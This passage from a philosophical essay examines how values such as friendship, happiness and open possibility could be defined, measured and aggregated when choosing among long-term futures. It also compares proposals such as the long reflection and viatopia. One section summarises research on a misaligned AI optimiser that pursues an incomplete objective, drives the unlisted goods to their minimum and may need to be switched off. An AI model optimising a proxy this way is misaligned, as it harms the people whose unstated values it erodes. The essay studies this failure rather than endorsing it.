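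One answer is to let different groups realise different possibilities. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), proposed that the best society for everyone would be a framework in which people can found whatever communities they like and leave those they dislike. Ord's picture of millions of worlds that each go their own way would provide ample room for such a framework. Several of the test futures could then exist side by side. A small, neighbourly planet would be one world among many, and even a strict community with a fixed way of life would be far less objectionable if its members could move elsewhere.

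This is probably the most attractive form of the view, because it doesn't make anyone choose a single best future for everybody. It still has drawbacks. Children who have known only one community may find it very hard to leave, even if the rules allow it. Some possibilities are also incompatible, since people who want the other galaxies left wild can't have that if anyone else settles them. And the framework would have to last. To stop one world from conquering the rest, somebody must have the power to enforce the framework, and people may never be free to change that part of it.

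## How to state such values precisely enough to decide by them

A minister may care about happiness, love and open possibility and still not know whether to back a policy that makes human survival slightly more likely but leaves people lonelier. To factor love into that decision, someone has to define it, choose something to observe, turn the observations into a scale, combine that scale with others, and allow for uncertainty about what will happen. Mistakes in the early steps are easy to miss because people are looking at numbers by the end.

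### Deciding what counts

People use "love" for what a parent feels for a newborn, what a patriot feels for her country, and what most of us feel for ice cream. Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, thinks these feelings have no interesting feature in common. Some share one feature and some another, as some members of a family share a nose and others a chin. He compares the word to "curry", whose dictionary definition also fits bouillabaisse. Nobody could learn the word from that definition, so we teach it by serving people various curries and a few dishes that aren't curries.

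We could narrow the word to close relationships between people, which is roughly what isolated comfort lacks. But deciding whether a relationship is close in the right way still takes some judgement about what is good. Friendship therefore resembles what the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called "thick" concepts, such as courage, treachery and brutality. Whether they apply depends on facts such as how somebody behaved, but applying them usually involves praising or condemning and gives people a reason to act. "Thin" concepts, such as good and right, evaluate things without describing them much.

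Specifying a value would be fairly easy if we could split a thick concept into a description and a verdict, because we could then give the description to a statistician and make only the verdict ourselves. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought we could split concepts this way, but Williams thought he was mistaken. On Hare's analysis, to call an act brutal is to say that it has certain features and that one ought not to do things with those features.

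An argument by John McDowell, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, suggests why. It concerns an outsider who can't even imagine the sexual morality behind the word "chaste". If a description settled which acts are chaste, he could learn it and predict how insiders would use the word in new cases. McDowell thinks he would fail. Similarly, a statistician who saw no point in friendship might notice that friends meet regularly, know each other's secrets and sometimes hand over money, and so count a blackmailer and his victim as friends. Philosophers call a concept *shapeless* if its instances have nothing in common that we could state in purely descriptive terms. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, examines how this idea supports the view that thick concepts can't be split.

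The argument doesn't prove that every description will fail. A good one may cover nearly all the cases that come up in practice, and we could add a clause about blackmail. But the clauses we think of will reflect the cases we have met, so a checklist for friendship that works well in Leeds today might be useless for judging the successors.

Keeping the thick word is also risky, because some thick concepts carry values we should reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "chaste", "lewd" and "blasphemous" as examples that many people find objectionable. The founders of guided contentment could have built their way of life around such words and been sure they were right. Even a concept we accept may not always be favourable. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many writers think that a thick concept can be positive in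 one context and negative in another. Loyalty, for example, is plausibly negative within a criminal gang.

More general words don't solve the problem. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, point out that developers who want helpful and harmless AI systems have not said what those systems should be helpful or harmless with respect to. The paper proposes starting from foundational values, deriving mid-level principles, and ending with rules for particular situations. That order is sensible, but the paper chose its five foundations (survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth) because humanity couldn't last without them. Isolated comfort, modest community and guided contentment all last equally long, so each presumably has enough of all five, and the list can't help us choose between them.

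Concepts like friendship are also vague. Two people who talk every day are close and two who once shared a taxi are not, but closeness doesn't begin at an exact amount of contact. We can draw a line by convention, as the law does when it makes people adults at eighteen, but it is sensible to try several reasonable lines. If a policy looks better than the alternatives under all of them, the vagueness doesn't affect which policy we should choose.

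### Choosing what to observe

Researchers can't observe friendship directly, so they count something that usually goes with it. In 1985 the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked people to name those with whom they had recently discussed important matters, and they named about three on average. In 2004 the average was about two, and roughly a quarter of people named nobody. Sociologists reported this in 2006 as a large increase in social isolation. But in 2013 Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin found that much of the apparent change came from particular interviewers, whose respondents named implausibly few people. Since researchers can be this unsure whether Americans had fewer confidants in 2004 than in 1985, we should be modest about our ability to score friendship in the year 5000.

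Measures also change as they pass between organisations. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about aligning both AI systems and institutions with what people value, gives the example of a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommendation system records her engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. All these figures may be accurate, but nobody is measuring connection. A user who scrolls compulsively and wishes she could stop can produce the same figures as one who is enjoying her friends' company.

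We can't observe even these substitutes in distant futures, so we have to predict them from things we can influence now, such as laws and technologies.

### Combining the scores

Suppose we have now scored the futures from 0 to 1 on happiness, relationships and open possibility. Open possibility combines openness with variety, so modest community scores lower on it because its small population limits the number of ways of life. Population size doesn't otherwise affect the scores. The scores are invented, and readers can substitute their own. The successors are left out because we can't tell from their description whether they love one another.

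The *arithmetic mean* adds the three scores and divides by three. The *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes the cube root.

| Future | Happiness | Relationships | Open possibility | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated comfort | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Modest community | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Guided contentment | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

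The two means rank the futures in opposite orders. With the arithmetic mean, high scores for happiness and possibility make up for the near absence of friendship. With the geometric mean, one very low score lowers the result sharply, as in the product-of-factors model. We could instead set a *floor*, a minimum score that a future must reach on every good. With a floor of 0.25, isolated comfort fails on relationships and guided contentment fails on possibility, so only modest community is acceptable.

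An *aggregation rule* combines the scores for several goods into one ranking. People who agree about every score can still disagree about which future is best if they use different rules. Choosing a rule is therefore a moral decision, though it can look like a technical one.

These calculations are also meaningful only if the scales have certain properties. For the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 has to be worth the same wherever it occurs and whichever good it concerns. For the geometric mean, equal *proportional* gains have to be worth the same, so that doubling relationships from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for as much as doubling happiness from 0.4 to 0.8. This requires zero to mean that the good is absent. Suppose we decided that even nodding to one's neighbours counts for something, and moved the zero so that every future's relationships score rose by 0.3. Isolated comfort would then have the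 highest geometric mean, 0.70 against 0.68 for modest community, although nobody's relationships would have changed.

Ranking cases isn't enough for either mean. We may be confident that people in guided contentment have better relationships than people in modest community without knowing whether the difference is 0.15 or 0.4. The geometric mean also fails if scores can be negative, since multiplying two negative scores gives a positive number. The test futures avoid this problem because they contain no torture or famine, but a real future might.

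### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income for each country. Until 2010 the index used an arithmetic mean, so high incomes could fully make up for short lives. The Programme switched to a geometric mean that year, partly to stop this.

Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, criticised the change in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. He asked how much extra income per person would raise a country's index by as much as one extra year of life expectancy. If L is life expectancy in years and Y is annual income per person in dollars, the answer under the 2010 formula is approximately

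Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

Here 20 years and $163 are the levels the index counted as zero, and ln is the natural logarithm, which the index used because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Zimbabwe had a life expectancy of 47 and an income of $176, so under the index an extra year of life there was worth about 50 cents. In Qatar it was worth nearly $9,000. An arithmetic mean of the same components would have given about $18 for Zimbabwe, which is still very low but 36 times as much.

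So if Zimbabwe's health system had collapsed and life expectancy had fallen by two years, one extra dollar of annual income per person would have kept the country's index from falling. This follows from the same feature that made the geometric mean attractive. Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero, and under a geometric mean, a tiny gain in a score that low can offset large losses in the others.

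Jeni Klugman, who had directed the 2010 report, and two colleagues replied that nobody meant the index to put a price on life. That fairly describes its purpose. But governments watch their rankings closely, and one that wanted to rise would still have gained more from a dollar than from a year of life.

The same thing happens in isolated comfort. Under the geometric mean, raising relationships there from 0.10 to 0.11 would justify letting happiness fall from 0.95 to about 0.86. Some people will accept that trade and others will find it absurd, but few would notice it from the formula alone. Ravallion thought a different formula could penalise uneven scores without such strange results. He also wanted the trade-offs in any index to be more explicit, which seems the more useful suggestion, since every formula involves trade-offs.

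### Incommensurable futures

Both means assume that we can place any two futures on a single scale, which may not be possible. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that people have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Here, two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

The main argument that such cases exist is the *small-improvement argument*. Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and who finds neither career better. Suppose the legal career then improves slightly, perhaps with a little more pay. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the legal career would now be better. But she may reasonably still think that neither is better, so they weren't equal to begin with.

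Many people may feel the same about isolated comfort and modest community. If someone finds neither better, curing hay fever in isolated comfort is unlikely to make her prefer it. But any rule that gives each future a single number implies that the cure makes isolated comfort better, because if neither number is larger, they are equal, and the slightest addition to one makes it larger.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. The simplest reply is that one career is better or the two are equal, and the person just doesn't know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Chang's view that such items can stand in a fourth relation, being *on a par*. She compares Michelangelo with Mozart for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Now imagine a series of sculptors that starts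 with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with that last sculptor, and Chang doubts that one small difference in creativity could make comparison impossible. If it can't, we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo too.

John Broome thinks that supposed cases of incommensurability are cases of vagueness. His argument compares modest community with versions of isolated comfort that contain more and more friendship. The early versions are worse than modest community and the late ones are better. Suppose that the versions in between are incommensurable with it. The border between these and the better versions is surely vague. For a version on that border, it is false that it is worse than modest community, but not false that it is better. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make it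 better. But then it wasn't on the border, so the border must be sharp, which is hard to believe. He concludes that none of the versions is incommensurable with modest community, and that for those in between it is vague which future is better.

Broome's claim about lopsided comparisons, which he calls the *collapsing principle*, is controversial, and several philosophers have published counterexamples. The dispute makes little difference to a minister who must decide quickly, since on either view further study of the two futures wouldn't show which is better. It matters more to someone writing the rules, because if "better" is vague here, we can make it more precise by agreement, as we did with "adult". If the options are incommensurable, we may be able to agree on which to choose, but our agreement can't make that option better.

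Incommensurability needn't stop anyone from choosing. Amartya Sen thinks a choice is justified if no other option is better, so on his view we may choose either of two incommensurable futures. But a series of such choices can leave people with a worse version of what they started with. Suppose a society leaves modest community for a slightly worse version of isolated comfort, which is incommensurable with it, and a century later moves to a slightly worse version of modest community. Both steps are justified on Sen's view. Broome advises an individual to stick to a choice unless she is prepared to disown it, and Chang thinks people can commit themselves to one option and so gain new reasons to stay with it. Neither remedy works as well across generations, because the people who make the later choice didn't make the earlier one. A written record of what earlier generations gave up, and why,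 would at least help later ones notice when they are choosing a worse version of it.

Raz also had a more basic objection to scoring love. If somebody offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you will probably be indignant at the offer itself, not the amount. Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He may be right about spouses, but a government that decides how much to spend on parks and on policing already affects friendship. It can weigh those effects without asking citizens to put a price on their friends.

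### Adding the chance of extinction

Policies lead to futures only with some probability. Suppose one policy gives a 95 per cent chance of isolated comfort and another gives a 90 per cent chance of modest community. Under both, the only other outcome is extinction, which we score as zero. With arithmetic means, the expected values are 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.62 and 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, so the first policy is better. With geometric means, they are 0.95 × 0.44 = 0.42 and 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, so the second is better, although its risk of extinction is twice as high.

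The rules also differ in how much extra risk they allow. By the arithmetic mean, modest community would lose even if its policy guaranteed survival, since 0.60 is less than 0.62. By the geometric mean, its policy would stay ahead until the chance of survival fell to about 70 per cent. If we multiplied the scores without taking the cube root, that figure would be about 38 per cent. The futures would still keep the same order, as they do in the product-of-factors model with or without its fifth root.

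Moorhouse and MacAskill defined their percentages by gambles, so it makes sense to multiply those percentages by probabilities. Nobody has defined the scores in the table that way, but we can still test a rule by asking whether we would accept the gambles it recommends. Accepting a 62 per cent chance of extinction to avoid an almost certain future of happy loners seems reckless, and most people would probably reject simple multiplication for that reason.

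Incommensurability is also harder to handle under uncertainty, as a case adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare shows. Suppose that isolated comfort and modest community are incommensurable, and that a coin toss will decide which we get. One policy gives isolated comfort on heads and modest community on tails. The other gives modest community on heads and isolated comfort on tails, and also cures hay fever either way. The second policy seems clearly better, because it offers the same chances of the same futures plus a cure. But if the coin lands heads, the second policy gives modest community without hay fever, which is no better than the isolated comfort the first would have given, and the same goes for tails. Anyone who prefers the second policy therefore has to accept that a policy can be better even though its result won't be better whichever way the coin lands.

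### When people aim at the score

A measure that describes the world well can stop doing so when people try to raise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control, an observation now called *Goodhart's law*. For example, the number of confidants a person names is a reasonable sign of friendship as long as nobody cares about the number. If a government paid towns according to their average, people would soon name mere acquaintances. Edelman and colleagues describe something similar in education, where political pressure to raise test scores crowds out debate about whether schools produce creative or well-rounded citizens.

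In these examples, we remembered to include a good but measured it badly. Leaving a good out altogether may be worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model in which people care about L goods but give a machine an objective that includes only some of them. A state of the world, s, lists the amount of each good. People's overall utility, U(s), rises with every good. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C represents the use of resources and also rises with every good, so more of one good eventually means less of another.

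If the machine's efforts settle into a final state, every good missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted good a little further and use the freed resources to increase a good that the objective includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

This might not be a disaster if the lowest level were tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is a disaster, with utility eventually falling to or below any given level. The first is that, for every level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The second is that some omitted good can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the general guarantee holds only if the compactness condition does.

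They also show that a form of diminishing returns is enough for compactness if U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each good, and the cost of a little more of any good never falls below some fixed positive amount. Diminishing returns here means that, for each good, the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it uses, never rises as we get more of the good and approaches zero.

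Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their objective includes only two of these. Optimizing this objective raises overall utility at first, but utility then levels off and eventually falls below where it started, whichever two they chose. The early rise is worrying because it can make an incomplete objective look successful for quite a while.

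In the scored example, no good can fall below zero, so losses are limited. How much an omission matters then depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose we leave out relationships, and a powerful optimiser raises happiness and open possibility to 1 but reduces relationships to 0. The arithmetic mean is 0.67, higher than for any future in the table, so someone who trusts that rule has little reason to fear forgetting one of the three goods. The geometric mean is 0, the lowest possible score, so by that rule the same omission is disastrous.

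The model assumes that every good uses up resources that could go to the others. That is doubtful for friendship, which often comes from working or playing together, and destroying friendship might make people less happy. The model also assumes that the machine pursues one fixed objective for ever and that nobody interferes. Most governments don't fit this description, since they lose elections and run out of money. The founders of guided contentment come closer, and so would any very capable system whose only aim, given by us, was to keep humans alive. Such a system would have no reason to prefer a free civilisation to a few thousand people in well-guarded enclosures.

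Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could hold every good left out of its objective at its present level, but that is hard to do for goods nobody has thought of. Or people could revise the objective regularly, each time naming the goods where a small increase would now add the most value for the resources used. They prove that revision brings steady improvement as long as the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them keep revising. If it might waste resources, the only safe policy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

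Lawyers have long faced a similar problem, because no contract can cover everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, since both have to turn their intentions into something they can implement. When a contract doesn't cover a case, a court can often work out what the parties would reasonably have wanted, but there would be no such court in a future that someone has fixed permanently.

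### Deciding without a complete formula

Some researchers hope to avoid these failures by describing values more fully from the start. Edelman and colleagues call for *thick models of value*, which would record why people care about something and how it relates to other things they care about. They think preference rankings don't distinguish values from addictions, and that plain text is too easy to fill with slogans. One method they describe, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It records what each person would pay attention to when choosing well, instead of asking whether they are "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Asked about friendship, someone might say she looks for whether people can admit weakness to each other, which would exclude the blackmailer.

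This should help us decide what counts and what to observe. According to the paper, though, the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. It also helps less with the later steps, because full descriptions of friendship and freedom don't determine how much of one to give up for the other. Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a more comprehensive value that explains when each should take priority. For example, respect for the listener may explain when honesty should give way to tact. That works for some conflicts, but nobody has yet found such a value for the choice between isolated comfort and guided contentment.

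Concrete cases can partly replace definitions. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon quotes Williams's remark that people who have acquired a thick concept can agree on whether it applies to a new situation. If so, a collection of judged cases may convey what we mean by friendship better than any definition, and the test futures are a small collection of this kind. Cases also help us notice mistakes, since it is much easier to see that something is wrong with isolated comfort than what is wrong with an arithmetic mean. But different rules can fit the same cases and then give different answers about the next one, and our reactions to cases can depend on their wording.

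If people can't agree on how much each good should count, they can try a range of weights. Suppose that happiness, relationships and possibility may each have any weight from 25 to 45 per cent, with the weights adding up to 100 per cent. Modest community then comes first throughout this range under a weighted geometric mean, but never under a weighted arithmetic mean. Analysts therefore need to vary the rule as well as the weights. An analyst who used only one of these rules would find that modest community's position never changed, and could mistakenly report that the result was robust.

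Floors appeal to people who think some losses can't be compensated for. Nussbaum's list sets floors, and so does Ruan's theory in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a preprint about what should count as valuable if machines come to do most intellectual work. Ruan thinks that once a good falls below a critical threshold, gains in other goods can't make up for it. A floor is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to say exactly how much friendship is worth. But a great deal depends on where it is set. If the floor had been 0.20 instead of 0.25, guided contentment would have passed, and it would then have beaten modest community by the arithmetic mean.

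Floors are also dangerous when extinction is possible. If we treat every future below the floor as worthless, then a policy with a 1 per cent chance of modest community and a 99 per cent chance of extinction is better than one with a 95 per cent chance of isolated comfort that falls below the floor. Almost nobody believes the first policy is better. It makes more sense to use a floor to exclude a policy when a reasonably safe alternative exists, and to drop the floor when meeting it would probably mean extinction.

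The most cautious remedy is a *partial ranking*, which ranks one future above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This requires no weights, and the scales only have to put cases in order. It can't rank the three futures in the table, since each is better than each of the others in some respect. But it would rank isolated comfort below a version whose people were just as happy and free but had more friends, so it can guide reforms even when it can't choose between whole societies.

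A partial ranking works better for policies than one might expect from the table. Ruan lists the choices people should make explicit before measuring flourishing, including who benefits, over what period, compared with what, and who has the right to decide. Most of these choices hardly matter for a better air filter or a telescope that finds asteroids. Both make extinction less likely without making anybody lonelier or less free, so they rank higher on both means, with any weights and any sensible floor. A world government with total surveillance does not rank higher in all these cases, because it increases safety by reducing freedom.

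## Whether to leave the values to a later or wider decision

A government can buy better air filters without deciding what the future is for, but choosing between isolated comfort and guided contentment requires that decision. Some writers on existential risk think we should postpone such choices. We would protect or set up a process that is likely to find the values, rather than state them now.

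One reason to postpone is that we may be making moral mistakes as serious as those of past centuries. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* cites Karl Popper's point that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. That includes which ways of life are worth living. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

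### Four proposals

The simplest proposal is to ensure only that people survive. Nobody can undo extinction, but survivors can still decide what to do, and could even decide to die out. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. For example, a town that hasn't dammed a valley can still do so later, but it can't easily get the valley back once it is flooded. The argument matters most to pessimists, because someone who suspects that the future will contain more misery than happiness may still want humanity to survive so that wiser people can settle the question.

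Ord proposes a more organised process, in which humanity would first reach *existential security*, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then begin a *long reflection*, in which people patiently discuss what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. This could take centuries, but by Ord's figures, waiting that long would lose us only a tiny share of the galaxies we could otherwise reach.

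In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as the goal that programmers should give an extremely powerful AI. He begins with the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this does better to give him box B. The AI would do something similar for humanity by working out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agree, and it would need less agreement to prevent a particular future than to bring one about. Part of Yudkowsky's aim was to stop the programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else. He has since said that the idea is too ambitious for the first such AI anyone builds.

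The most general proposal is MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), which defines a *viatopia* as a stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but their designs usually look dreadful to later generations. *Protopians* solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects them to if AI soon far exceeds human abilities. He compares us to people lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but can see that they should climb to higher ground.

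To describe a viatopia, MacAskill adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things rational people want whatever else they want. For a whole society, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. Its decision-making would help people get what they value, and nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill calls the list provisional and regards the long reflection as one form a viatopia could take.

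| Proposal | Who decides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Option value | Whoever survives | Descendants who judge better than we do, can act together, and still have the options |
| Long reflection | Humanity, through discussion | Low and stable risk, no irreversible choices in the meantime, and the will to act on the conclusion |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI, working from people's present minds | A machine that can predict improved wishes, a rule for improving and combining them, and certainty that it will follow the rule |
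| Viatopia | Left open | Wealth, knowledge, peace, safety, open options, good debate and stable institutions |

People in guided contentment can't use any process that requires them to change how they live. Isolated comfort is more troubling because it could have everything on MacAskill's list, which doesn't require anyone to have a friend. He could answer that isolated comfort would then be a good starting point, because free and thoughtful people would eventually notice what they were missing. But people who have grown up without friends may find it hard to judge what friendship is worth. The list may therefore need to include some of the goods, such as friendship, that people are supposed to reflect on.

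### Why option value is weaker than it looks

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine the option later people would have to not settle space if they saw that it would be bad. They think this option has some value on nearly every moral view, but not much.

To decide well about settling space, later people would need better values than ours or a better idea of what settlement would be like. They would have to act on their conclusion even if they could make a fortune by ignoring it. They would also have to coordinate well enough to keep everyone from setting off, since a single group of settlers might start the process. Being slightly wiser than we are wouldn't help unless it enabled them to do all of this.

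The more serious problem is that people thoughtful enough to give up settling the galaxy for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly decently, so they are the ones we least need to stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would.

Suppose later people are equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful people settle space, there is a 90 per cent chance that the result is worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If careless people do, the chances are 50 per cent each. The expected value is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. If careful people can foresee a bad result and stay at home instead, which is worth 0, the expected value rises to 4.5. Bad outcomes originally contributed −3 to the total, so the option to stay at home removes only a sixth of the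 expected harm, because the rest comes from careless people, who wouldn't use it.

In their own model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz are 90 per cent confident that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and they find that the option is worth 0.07. If the possible values followed a bell curve centred on zero, the power to avoid every bad future would be worth about 0.22. So the option isn't negligible, but a pessimist who relies on it is mostly relying on the good futures to turn out well. The option also disappears if a few people permanently fix how everyone lives, so it is as much a reason to prevent lock-in as to prevent extinction.

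### Whether later people would find the good

The other proposals also depend on what people would do with more time and better information. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, assumes that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, and asks whether people would reach one of them. One way would be for most people with power to arrive at the correct moral view and act on it.

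Acting on moral discoveries is harder than it sounds. Alice may want to help the poor, and believe this is the best thing she can do, without wanting to do whatever is best. If she learned that something else was better, she would go on helping the poor. A society of people like Alice might be very pleasant, but its moral discoveries wouldn't change what it did.

People today widely agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, but Forethought argues that this agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them, because they are useful for almost any goal. For example, a life designed for as much pleasure as possible might be constant bliss with hardly any desires, which would look nearly worthless to someone who thinks welfare consists in fulfilling desires. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could be close now and still diverge widely after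 much more of it.

Past moral progress is some encouragement to leave the values to a later decision, though history is bound to look like progress if we judge it by present values. Much of that progress also happened because the victims protested. Chickens can't protest, and people slaughter some 200 million of them every day. Digital servants wouldn't protest either if their designers had made them enjoy serving.

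Better advice might not help much, because people tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. People may also not want to act as their wiser selves would. If you suspected that after countless years of reflection you would no longer put your partner's interests above a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

Greater wealth could make people more generous, since they eventually run out of things they want for themselves. But billionaires now give away about 6 per cent of what they could spend each year without touching their capital. They have around $16 trillion between them, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion.

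Forethought mainly argues that people are unlikely to agree, whatever the nature of morality. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anybody wants, they may well be very strange, and people might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, nothing would lead people to the same view. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best, and so about what to fill the galaxies with.

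Both halves of this argument depend on only a narrow range of futures being nearly as good as possible. If a wide range of happy futures is that good, people can disagree about a great deal and still reach an excellent one. It is also a guess that moral truths would fail to motivate people. The claim that slaves are their owners' equals once seemed outlandish to many people, but it moved a good number of them to act.

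The essay presents trade between people who never agree as more promising. Suppose most people want a happy, peaceful civilisation in the Milky Way and hardly care about other galaxies, while a minority want as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the majority keep the Milky Way and the minority take the rest, the minority give up only one galaxy in about 20 billion. People can also combine their goals. For example, those who value bliss and those who value wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

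Trade is less useful when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If each wants to devote every galaxy to the worship of its own god, neither has much to offer the other. People might also make threats, as when someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over their resources. On views that give extra weight to suffering, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Minorities also need something to trade with. If a handful of people hold all the power, the correct moral view may have no supporters among them. A majority that decides everything may ban what a minority values most.

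MacAskill once estimated that the future, if we survive, would have less than 1 per cent of the value it could have. After working through these arguments, he estimates 5 to 10 per cent. The numbers are guesses, but the reasoning affects which process we should want. The long reflection aims for an answer people can share. If they probably won't agree on one, spreading power widely, protecting minorities and preventing threats become more important, so that people who disagree can still get much of what they value.

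### Whether choosing a process already takes a stand

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that Ord's plan is circular. He wants humanity to make itself safe from existential risk before it discusses what its potential is. But an existential risk is a threat to that potential, so we can't tell whether we are safe until we know what we are protecting. Cremer and Kemp accept that hardly anyone would want to live through a nuclear winter, but beyond such cases, people disagree about what the risks are. A person who hopes to transcend human biology will see a slowdown in technology as a danger, while someone else will see the technology itself as the danger.

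Ord writes that once humanity is safe, "we will have time to think". Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the same doubt about viatopia, and added that if we could have a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it.

Even if everyone takes part, somebody has to choose the rule for reaching a decision. Suppose three equally large groups vote on three of the test futures. The first group ranks isolated comfort first, then modest community, then guided contentment. The second ranks modest community first, then guided contentment, then isolated comfort. The third ranks guided contentment first, then isolated comfort, then modest community. Two thirds of the voters prefer isolated comfort to modest community, two thirds prefer modest community to guided contentment, and two thirds prefer guided contentment to isolated comfort.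 If they vote on two futures and the winner then faces the third, the future left out of the first vote always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the outcome. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

Timing can matter too. Forethought points out that people who bargain while fairly poor may be satisfied with comfort and security and leave distant galaxies to others, but once they are rich, they may want galaxies as well.

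Yudkowsky's machine still requires these choices. Someone has to decide whose wishes it should improve, how it should weigh strong intuitions against simple principles, and how far an improved wish may depart from the original. Yudkowsky would start with all living humans. He argues that if these people would want animals to count after thinking it over, the machine will make animals count. This is reasonable, but it leaves the animals dependent on human sympathy.

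The best reply to the circularity objection is that no process is neutral, but some commit us to much less than others. Asking people to debate freely and keep their options open requires some values, but far fewer than choosing a way of life for them. A process can also correct an injustice in its own starting point. In 1918, for example, a British Parliament that only men had elected gave the vote to millions of women.

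MacAskill makes a similar point with the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. According to the summary *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he admires it for locking in a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiment, rather than an outcome. The example also supports the critics. The Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade amendments to that clause until then. Americans eventually abolished slavery by amendment, but only after a civil war. A process is best at correcting mistakes whose victims can make themselves heard, so it needs special safeguards for animals, digital minds and people not yet born.

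We can therefore compare processes by the mistakes they would let people correct later. This test already counts heavily against guided contentment. The test assumes that we might be wrong, so the founders of guided contentment would have no reason to accept it if they were certain they had found the best life. But people with very different values can accept it as long as they have some doubt.

It is less clear whether the process should ever end. If a long reflection concluded by permanently fixing the best way of life, it would produce a better-informed version of guided contentment. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never treats its answer as final. That would avoid permanent mistakes, but it would frustrate anyone who values something that needs permanent protection, such as a galaxy that nobody ever settles.

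### Whose values count now

People have to make decisions about existential risk long before any such process finishes. Cremer and Kemp think a small group with unusual values has too much influence over these decisions. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the duty to bring about as much welfare as possible) and *strong longtermism*, the view that we should often choose whatever has the best effects on the far future. They present this as an ideal type and accept that individual writers hold it to different degrees.

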